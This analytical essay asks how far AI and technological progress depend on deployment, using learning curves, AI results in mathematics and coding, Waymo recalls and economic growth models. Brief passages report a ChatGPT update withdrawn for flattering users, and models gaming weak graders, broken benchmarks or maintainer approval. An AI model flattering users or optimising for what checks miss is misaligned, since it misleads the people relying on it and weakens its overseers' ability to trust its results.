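Whether a generation can be skipped depends on what engineers learn from it that they need for the next one. If they can design the $25 version only after seeing how the $50 version fails in production, they cannot skip the $50 version. Irwin and Klenow found only weak transfer of learning between generations of memory chips, which suggests that production experience with an old generation does little to lower the cost of the next. But their cost data cannot show whether designers needed the old chips to invent the new ones.

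Even if a firm can skip generations, production can still cut the cost of the $25 version by more than half. How quickly customers get the remaining improvements depends on production, after research has determined how good the starting point is.

### Why some knowledge has to wait

Firms need production experience for different reasons, though Young's theory treats it as a single thing. Researchers may not understand the process, may not have seen its rare failures, may have to wait years for a result, or may not know what people want. Running more tests at the same time helps with some of these problems but does little for others.

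| What researchers lack | Where they could find it | Would more tests at once save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how a process works | A realistic pilot line, often without customers | Yes, if the tests are accurate enough |
| Knowledge of rare failures | A large number of units in realistic use | Yes, if somebody makes enough units |
| Results that take years | Long tests, service records or a reliable early sign | Very little |
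| Knowledge of what people want | Customers, or users with unusually advanced needs | Partly |

**Unknown physics** includes Bekaert's interacting machines and Pisano's living cells. Automated research looks most promising here, because a pilot line can run without buyers. Some of the missing knowledge is also already known to someone. In the 1970s, US Air Force researchers were trying to make engine parts from titanium aluminide, a light alloy, by baking metal powder. According to the National Academies, an executive at a titanium company told them at a conference in 1975 that the industry was not equipped for this and that they should cast the parts instead. They changed course and lost years, which an earlier conversation would have saved without any deployment.

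Detecting rare failures reliably takes many patients or units. If a drug has a serious side effect in one patient in 5,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 55% chance of including no case. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a firm needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. It can run these tests side by side, but somebody has to make and operate the units. Testing driverless cars is difficult for the same reason, because serious crashes are rare per mile.

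The same arithmetic helps explain why improvement slows as output grows. Suppose a product has ten faults that each show up once in 10 units, ten that show up once in 100 and ten that show up once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in output then reveals about the same number of new faults. Lapré describes a study by Li and Rajagopalan in which the cumulative number of defective units explained learning better than the cumulative number of good ones, which fits the idea that firms learn mainly from failures.

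By the late 1990s, General Electric had run engine parts made of titanium aluminide through 1,500 cycles of heating, running and cooling with no problems. Engine designers still hesitated to use it and preferred materials with long service records, because a failure could endanger 300 passengers. Their caution was partly reasonable. If every cycle carried the same risk, 1,500 cycles without a failure would show only that the risk was below about 1 in 500 per cycle, and a risk of 1 in 500 is far too high for an airliner. General Electric has since used the material for blades in one of its airliner engines.

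A failure in testing can also set back a good technology. By the end of the 1960s, engineers at Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, had made turbine blades that were each a single metal crystal. Such blades withstand higher temperatures, which makes engines more efficient. They reached the commercial market only in 1982, partly because some blades of a related type had failed in a military test. The company then spent five years on intensive research into the remaining problems. Customers played no part in this delay, so better researchers might have shortened it considerably.

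Some new materials take less time. In 1984 researchers discovered the strong neodymium magnets now common in motors, and commercial production began in 1986. The magnets met an existing need, because the supply of an ingredient in earlier magnets had become uncertain.

Testing more units does not speed up learning when the result itself takes years to appear. An apple tree needs about five years to bear fruit, so growing a thousand of them for one year would not show how they fruit. Breeders may wait 15 years to learn whether a seedling will be a dwarf. Bohn and Lapré describe two ways in which botanists have tried to shorten the wait. One is to insert a poplar gene that makes the trees flower after about a year. The other is to use DNA tests to pick out promising seedlings, which reduces the number they have to grow by 75%.

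Medical researchers can take a similar shortcut when an early sign reliably predicts a later outcome. People infected with HIV can go for years without developing AIDS, which made trials of treatments slow. In the early 1990s, new tests could measure the amount of virus in the blood. John Mellors and colleagues used them on blood plasma that other researchers had stored from 1,600 patients ten years earlier, and compared the results with how long the patients survived. More than 99% of those with a low level survived for six years, compared with 30% of those with a very high level. Controlled trials later confirmed that treatments which lowered the amount of virus also slowed the disease.

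The work was quick only because the years of waiting had already passed and somebody had kept the samples. AI could search existing records for other early signs, and any that proved reliable would speed up later experiments. But where nobody has kept records, or the product is new, researchers would still have to wait for the first set of outcomes.

An early sign can also mislead. Avandia, a diabetes drug with sales of $3.2 billion in 2006, lowered blood sugar, which doctors regard as a good sign that a treatment works. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled dozens of trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of death from heart disease by 64%. Bohn and Lapré treat the case as a tragic failure of a short experiment. Later evidence was more reassuring, and the US regulator removed some of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Only longer trials that recorded heart attacks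 and deaths could settle whether the drug harmed the heart.

**Unknown wants.** Reed argues that some facts about demand do not exist until people face a real choice. Companies with users can learn other facts about demand very quickly. According to Bohn and Lapré, Google tests changes on about 1% of the relevant searches, which can mean a million searches in a day. If half of these show an altered page and 30.3% of users click on a result instead of 30.0%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A research team without a product in use could not run this experiment, however capable it was.

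Fast results are also less informative here, because a click today is only an early sign of whether a customer will stay. Bohn and Lapré warn that a change can have opposite effects in the short and long run, but tracking customers for years is slower and gives noisier results.

Manufacturers can learn some of what users want before a product exists. Von Hippel and Glen Urban studied firms that used computers to lay out printed circuit boards, and identified "lead users" whose needs were ahead of the rest of the market. Of these lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the other users. When the researchers turned the lead users' ideas into a product concept, users in general preferred it to the alternatives. A manufacturer could have learnt much of what its market wanted by visiting a few advanced firms. But those firms knew what they needed because they were already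 designing difficult boards with the tools of the time.

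## What AI's own record shows

AI's record in different fields is a partial test of how much progress needs deployment, because the fields differ in how easily and accurately people can check answers. A program can check a mathematical proof. Automatic software tests are fast but miss many errors, and driverless cars have to be tested on the road.

| Field | Quick check | What it can miss | Final check |
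|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof-checking program | Whether the theorem is the intended one | Mathematicians read the statement |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Poor design, unstated requirements | Maintainers and users |
| Driving | Simulation | Situations nobody thought to simulate | Public roads |
| Robots that handle objects | Simulation and laboratory trials | Unfamiliar objects and rooms | Homes and factories |

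### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

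Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof within about a day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). They ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

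AI's progress in proving theorems needed almost no deployment because a theorem is true whether or not anybody uses it. A proof doesn't wear out, and Lean catches any fault that a user could find. An AI system can therefore make as many attempts as its computing power allows and find out immediately which ones work.

The accuracy of the check matters most when success is rare. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 at a hard problem is a valid proof. A checker that never accepts a false proof accepts only that one. A grader that accepts 1% of false proofs would also pass about 100 of them, so about 99% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. An AI system that learnt from this grader would mostly learn to make mistakes that the grader misses.

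Alpöge's code depends on Mathlib, a library that took years of use to build, in which volunteer mathematicians have written out a large part of known mathematics for Lean. Claude had also learnt from what people had written about mathematics. Neither the library nor this writing involved selling an AI mathematician to customers, although the company's sales helped to pay for the model.

Mathematicians may need much longer to understand the proof than to confirm it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code himself, said that much work remained to understand its details. That work may matter for later mathematics, but AI proved the theorem without it. Months of public use would not have helped with the proof either. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed but found a new partial result, which Lean could check just as well.

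### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Programming comes close to mathematics in speed, since a computer can run a test suite in minutes. But the tests check only what somebody thought to test. Reed's figure, that maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, comes from a METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study's design makes it some of the best evidence on the question.

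METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary, so METR treated 68% as a full score. The figure that Reed cites already includes this adjustment. Some of the rejected code was badly written, some broke other parts of the program and some did not fix the problem.

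The AI systems had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Test scores may also have been rising faster than maintainers' approval, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best model at each date.

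Later evidence suggests that the gap persists in newer models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark in which open-source maintainers set the criteria for code they would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on an earlier version with smaller tasks. Cognition has a commercial interest because it sells a coding agent, but its method is sensible. The benchmark also shows that developers can bring some of the knowledge gained in use back into the laboratory. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, each task in the first version took about 40 hours of effort. That is a lot of work for a test question but little compared with finding the same faults after release.

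Records from real projects show a gap too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 54.4% of coding agents' changes meant to make software faster, compared with 73.3% of people's. The difference may not reflect ability alone, because people and agents may choose different problems, and maintainers may trust familiar contributors more.

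Acceptance by maintainers is also an imperfect check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 fixes for slow software that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Only 18 produced the improvement the study looked for, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. Fixes by human programmers may have the same problems. Still, a company that trained its models on merged changes would be teaching them to persuade maintainers, which is only partly the same as making software faster.

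Developers also aim at the tests. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, describes popular benchmarks as training goals and reports that AI companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for data that closely resembles those benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete work. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

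High scores have not yet made AI systems good employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee.

Models went from fixing a few bugs to writing most of the code at some AI companies largely by training on published code and automatic tests, so this record doesn't show that coding ability had to come from deployment. Models still fall short mostly in judging what a particular project needs, and users can supply a lot of evidence about that.

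### Training on what users accept

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that its Tab model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and Cursor uses these choices as a reward in reinforcement learning.

In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

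0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but bad ones interrupted them less often. Laboratory tests would struggle to produce this improvement, because it depends on what programmers find annoying. However, the improvement doesn't show that the model learnt to write code it could not write before.

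Training on user approval can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's tests before release had looked good, although some testers felt that something was slightly off. User feedback had helped cause the problem, and public use exposed it. A better test for flattery could have caught it before release, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add one.

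### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has the largest public record of AI at work in the physical world. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

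Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail in some situations that people handle easily. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

Waymo tests its software extensively in simulation before release, but several faults still reached the road, as the company has reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The clearest case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns school buses. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior,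 some cars classified themselves as blocking a stopped bus and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

Neither feature was dangerous alone, so testing each one separately would have missed the problem. Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most cars. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had a corrected version, whereas a human driver who makes this mistake corrects only their own driving. The process took eight weeks and involved 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

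Rain exposed another weakness in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car met an impassable flooded stretch of road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That one event led Waymo to change how its cars operated the same day and later to recall the software.

Freeway roadworks have been much harder to fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but in May seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. They either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A further software update reached every driverless car by the end of June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents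 in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The two new recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and one still has no remedy.

At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave nearly 3 million rides in those 40 days, so there was about one incident for every 260,000 rides. A trial of 10,000 similar rides would have had a 96% chance of no incidents. A trial only on freeways would have been more likely to produce one, and a trial with staged roadworks more likely still, but the testers would have had to know which kinds of roadworks to stage. A large fleet is good at finding situations its designers did not think of.

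Finding a fault does not guarantee a fix. Waymo had known about the problem with closed lanes since April and still had it in November, so a shortage of examples may not have been the main difficulty. People who have never driven through roadworks know what a row of cones means. Davidson could reasonably argue that Waymo's cars needed better learning methods more than additional miles, though nobody has shown that better methods alone would have been enough.

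Miles on the road also provide proof of safety, which better research cannot replace as easily. About 1.2 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so older miles may not show how safe the current ones are.

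### Robots

Robots that handle objects have less experience to draw on than cars do. Interconnects gives two reasons why robotics is progressing more slowly than language models. Different machines move in different ways, so one robot's experience may not be useful to another. Conditions also keep changing, so a robot needs retraining just to maintain its performance.

Some robot fleets already improve using data from their own operations. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, and said that a new AI model trained on its own logistics data would cut their travel time by 10%. This is a gain in routing on floors Amazon designed for the purpose, so it is weaker evidence about robots in ordinary rooms.

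Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported more relevant results in November 2025. Its robots first learnt tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso from human demonstrations. They then practised on their own, with people stepping in to correct mistakes, and the company trained the model on the successes, failures and corrections. On the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour. The result is good evidence that demonstrations cannot fully replace a robot's own experience. But the company organised the practice, so it resembles Bekaert's laboratory line more than a product in customers' hands.

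Other developers have bought or collected experience without selling robots. Generalist, another start-up, said in the same month that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would double its collection in about six months. Robots in service could collect data more cheaply, because customers would pay for their time, but they first have to be good enough for somebody to want them.

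### Where AI companies put their effort

How AI companies divide their spending would show which source of progress they value most, but little of this information is public. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of the products it sold. This fits the view that formal research drives AI progress, although a company may spend heavily on experiments simply because they are expensive.

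Meta used 16,000 of its 400,000 advanced chips, or 4%, to train its Llama 3 model, according to Interconnects. We can learn little from this share about the balance between research and use, because many of the other chips ran Meta's social networks and advertising, and some did research.

Human experts and data suppliers receive less money than chipmakers, but Reuters reported that Surge AI, which sells training data made by people, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Companies pay people to do realistic work so that a model can learn from it before any customer uses the model for that work. This practice is neither laboratory research in the usual sense nor deployment.

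The effect of user data is the hardest part to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic can train on conversations with individual users who have not opted out, but they exclude business customers' data by default, so they often cannot use the conversations most like paid professional work. Neither company publishes how much user data improves its models.

Hours of work would be another measure of how much AI progress requires deployment. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that researchers at leading AI companies do. They include keeping models running reliably for the public, which nobody can fully practise without users. The list doesn't cover how much time each task takes.

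### Other explanations for the pattern

AI has advanced furthest without deployment in the fields with the best automatic checks. This fits Bohn and Lapré's idea of fidelity in experiments, since a proof checker, unlike a driving simulator, is accurate in every respect that matters. But mathematics and programming also have a lot of published text, and mistakes there do little harm. Any of these three factors could explain why AI has advanced further in them.

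Text is probably only part of the explanation. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won, whereas the large literature on management and negotiation has not made AI superhuman at either. Text may be enough to bring a model close to the skill of the people who wrote it, but going further depends more on having a reliable way to check results.

The cost of hardware and accidents explains some of driving's slower progress, but physical tasks do not always need long deployment. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had trained mostly in simulation, with a little data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. A racecourse has fixed gates and no pedestrians, so the simulator had to be accurate about only a few things. City streets are harder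 to simulate because nobody can list everything that might appear on them.

Differences in investment may also explain why AI has improved more in some fields than in others. Interconnects argues that AI improves in the fields researchers focus on, and they have focused on code and mathematics partly because progress there is easy to measure. If so, other fields may catch up once companies build good checks for them, as Cognition did with maintainers' criteria.

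AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and driving in how much it depends on deployment. Automated tests can show within hours whether a change made training cheaper or lowered a model's prediction error. They are much less able to show which large project to start, or whether a model that scores well will be useful. Automated researchers could therefore improve quickly at making AI more efficient but still need people, or much better tests, to determine whether the resulting models had become more capable at ordinary work.

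## How much faster progress would go if only research sped up

AI has improved fastest in fields where a computer can check the results, so research could run well ahead of factories and clinics. How much this would speed up progress as a whole depends on the share of progress that faster research can speed up (s), the factor by which research speeds up (k), and how research and experience combine.

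Suppose that research and experience each bring improvements independently. A battery gets cheaper partly because chemists find better materials and partly because the factory wastes less, and neither has to wait for the other. If only research gets faster, the **additive formula** gives the overall speedup:

(1 − s) + s · k

Now suppose that the chemists can't choose their next material until the factory has tried the last one. Each round of improvement takes some research and then some production, and the **waiting formula** applies:

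1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a round takes 12 months and four of them are research, tenfold faster research cuts those four months to 12 days. The round still takes 8.4 months, so progress is only 1.4 times as fast. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

| Share s | Formula | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast | No limit on research speed |
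|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Additive | 4.0 | 34 | No ceiling |
| One third | Waiting | 1.4 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Additive | 6.4 | 60 | No ceiling |
| 0.6 | Waiting | 2.2 | 2.46 | 2.5 |

As k increases, the additive formula grows without limit, while the waiting formula approaches 1/(1 − s). The choice of formula matters much more than the research share. For a tenfold speedup of research, raising the share from one third to 0.6 increases the answer by about half, while switching from the waiting formula to the additive one roughly triples it.

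The factor k measures how much faster research delivers improvements, not how much more thinking goes into it. Under the formula Tom Davidson used for AI software, a hundred times as much thinking makes research about 4 to 10 times as fast if his exponent ρ is between −0.4 and 0. So the column for a tenfold speedup may be the more realistic one for a hundredfold increase in thinking.

### Where the shares come from

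The two shares come from the wartime study, where the time trend accounted for a third of the fall in labour hours and 60% of the fall in total unit costs. Labour hours per unit fell by 6.6% a month, so after a year a product took about 45% of the hours it had taken at the start. If research caused the whole time trend and became ten times as fast, that figure would be 4% under the additive formula and 32% under the waiting formula.

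But a time trend does not measure research, so research's true share could be lower or higher. If research accounted for only half of the one-third share, s is a sixth, and a tenfold research speedup would make progress 2.5 times as fast under the additive formula and 1.2 times as fast under the waiting formula. If research accounted for all of the 60% and half of the remainder, s is 0.8, and progress would be 8.2 times as fast under the additive formula and 3.6 times as fast under the waiting formula.

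These shares also don't fit the waiting formula, which needs the share of time in each round of improvement that goes to research. The wartime regressions divide up the rate at which costs fell, which is what the additive formula needs. Nobody recorded the time shares for wartime factories, so the figures of 1.4 and 2.2 are illustrations of how waiting works more than estimates for any real industry.

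### Between adding and waiting

Both formulas are special cases of a more general one:

speedup = ((1 − s) + s · k^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The additive formula has ρ = 1. The waiting formula has ρ = −1, so its elasticity of substitution is 0.5. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the speedup becomes k^s, which for k = 10 is 2.2 if s is one third and 4.0 if s is 0.6. When the elasticity is below 1, the speedup has a ceiling, which drops as the elasticity falls. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited research makes progress only 1.2 times as fast if s is one third and 1.5 times as fast if s is 0.6.

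The formulas also imply different priorities for what to improve next. If research has a share of one third and is already ten times as fast, doubling its speed again raises the additive speedup from 4.0 to 7.3 but the waiting speedup only from 1.43 to 1.46. Under the waiting formula, halving production time would help far more, raising the speedup from 1.43 to 2.7.

### Which formula fits the evidence

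The wartime regressions don't test the additive formula, because Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer chose in advance to add a time trend to an effect of experience. The regressions fit the data fairly well, but a test would require a period in which research sped up a great deal and production did not.

Better evidence that faster research alone would speed up progress comes from technologies that laboratories improved with almost no sales, and from drugs made by conventional chemistry, because researchers did not need to wait for a factory. The formula that accounts for waiting is a better fit for biotechnology drugs and for jet engines, whose wear airlines had to observe in service.

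Faster research can speed up a technology's progress at first, then have to wait for production once researchers have used up what experience has already taught. Suppose that a factory produces one year's worth of new observations each year, and that researchers have five years' worth still unstudied. If researchers work ten times as fast, they use up ten years' worth a year while the factory adds one, so the store runs out after about seven months. Progress then slows to the pace at which new observations arrive. An early burst of discoveries would therefore be weak evidence that research can continue at that speed for long without more production.

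Anthropic provides the best current example of a large speedup in one part of research. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a METR evaluation in which the company's overall pace of progress in AI capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff informally reported that internal tools had made researchers 12 times as productive.

With k = 12 and a total speedup of 2, the additive formula gives an s of 0.09. That would mean researchers' work produced only 9% of progress, which is hard to believe. The waiting formula gives a much more plausible 0.55, meaning about half the time went into work AI could speed up and the rest into things like waiting for experiments to run.

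The comparison depends on the staff's estimate. If researchers had become only three times as productive, the additive formula would give a share of one half, which is not absurd. More chips may also have raised the pace of progress, and the public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The example is about thinking and computing inside formal research, so it shows how waiting can limit a speedup but not how often research has to wait for customers.

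### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output.

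Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the result is exactly the ceiling of the waiting formula. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

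They also consider work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be half of all labour income and a third of GDP. If AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The conclusion that the gains would be small therefore depends mostly on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

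Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of US total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Better machines helped mainly because firms used them for more and more of the work. By this reasoning, if AI researchers designed much better machines but nobody put them to new uses, the gains would soon run out.

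The weakest part of the exercise is its measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this gap would shrink to 0.1 points.

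### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then let new ideas improve the machines and the better machines help produce more ideas. Growth speeds up in their simulations, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and come close to 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

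These figures come from the March 2026 draft and have changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19%. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog that criticises their work, reports a later version with an elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Jones and Tonetti issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. The slow start in the case based on past automation has remained through the revisions so far, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

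With an elasticity of 0.2, the least productive tasks strongly limit output. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) quotes two results from the November discussion of the paper. Becoming ten times as productive at tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while becoming a tenth as productive at them cuts output by 68% at first. An elasticity of 0.2 matches both results, giving a gain of about 0.25% and a loss of 68%. Such a loss is believable for a few hours when a computer failure grounds aircraft. Over several years, people would move to the failing tasks or find other ways to do them, so the low elasticity probably describes sudden changes better than slow ones.

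The simulations also do not quite answer the question of what happens if only research speeds up. In the model, research uses the same goods and tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI automates both together, and nobody learns anything from production. Ideas grow according to

new ideas per year = q · R / Q²

where R is spending on research, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. A permanent hundredfold increase in R, with everything else unchanged, would eventually make Q about 4.6 times as large, because each idea makes later ones harder to find. In the version based on past automation, machines would become more than 500 times as productive at their tasks. People would become only about twice as productive at theirs.

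So a burst of research could produce much better machines while output remained limited by the work people do. It would also make machines cheaper than people for more tasks, which in the model eventually removes the weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

Bayesian Investor accepts this logic but expects the weak links to disappear much sooner. It predicts that general-purpose robots will work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because no essential task would still need human labour. It also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The point about elasticity is correct, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes if machines can do everything. The date is much less certain, because Bayesian Investor says robots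 mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, and data has been slow and expensive to collect so far.

### What scientists report

Scientists already have many more ideas than they can test, according to the survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The full report, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, appeared in September and combines three sources of data:

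- about 15 million anonymised conversations and other interactions with Google's Gemini models, from which the researchers picked out scientific work
- an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, for jobs such as predicting protein structures or the weather
- the survey itself

The scientists said they saved nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is enough to do about 21% more of the same work. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what AI produces. Spending exactly a quarter would reduce the gain to about 15%.

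About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. We would expect this if research has to wait for experiments. In biology and chemistry, checking an AI's prediction often means running the experiment, so a better model does not necessarily shrink the backlog.

These answers are good evidence about what scientists notice in their own work, but poor evidence about how much faster science is moving, because nobody compared the scientists' discoveries with those of similar scientists without AI. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. People are also bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help, so the seven hours could be much too high or much too low.

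Extra ideas can still be useful even if the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory can run one experiment a month, and AI gives it 100 ideas to choose from each month instead of 10. If the scientists could rank the ideas perfectly, the best one would exceed the average by about 1.6 times as much as before. The laboratory would then make more progress without running more experiments, though far less than ten times as much.

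Scientists may not be choosing this way. About half of those surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, Gamble reports from an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu suspects that many of the untested hypotheses are worth testing, but his team did not examine their quality.

### Scenarios for scientific output

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not Charles Jones), presents a framework for estimating AI's effect on particular fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that the effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These are closely related to s, k and ρ.

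Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity, output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold, EconoTimes reported in November 2026 in *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. They estimate that output in chemistry and biology could rise three- or fourfold, because physical work would limit it. Broad use of today's AI could double output in some fields.

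Under the waiting formula, if unlimited speed at everything except physical work gives a 15-fold gain in computer science and statistics, then physical work takes up about 7% of the time in those fields. A three- or fourfold gain in chemistry and biology means the share there is between a quarter and a third. I inferred these shares from the formula, and the economists don't give them. A stronger bottleneck would make the shares smaller.

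Amodei expects a tenfold speedup in biology, which under the same formula would require physical work to take up no more than a tenth of the time.

Output here means research results, not finished products. A paper on a promising molecule counts as output long before a trial shows whether it helps anybody, so the speedup in treatments reaching patients could be much smaller than three or four times.

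### Speeding up the slow steps

Amodei's answer is that AI would not leave the slow steps as they are. It could design robots to run experiments around the clock, or find ways to run clinical trials with fewer patients. If the slow steps become m times as fast, the waiting formula becomes

1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k)

With s at one third and k at 10, making the slow steps twice as fast raises the overall speedup from 1.4 to 2.7, and making them ten times as fast raises it to 10. But slow steps rarely all speed up together. If robots made half of them ten times as fast but the other half, waiting for cells to grow, took as long as before, the overall speedup would be 2.5.

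James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. He said experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

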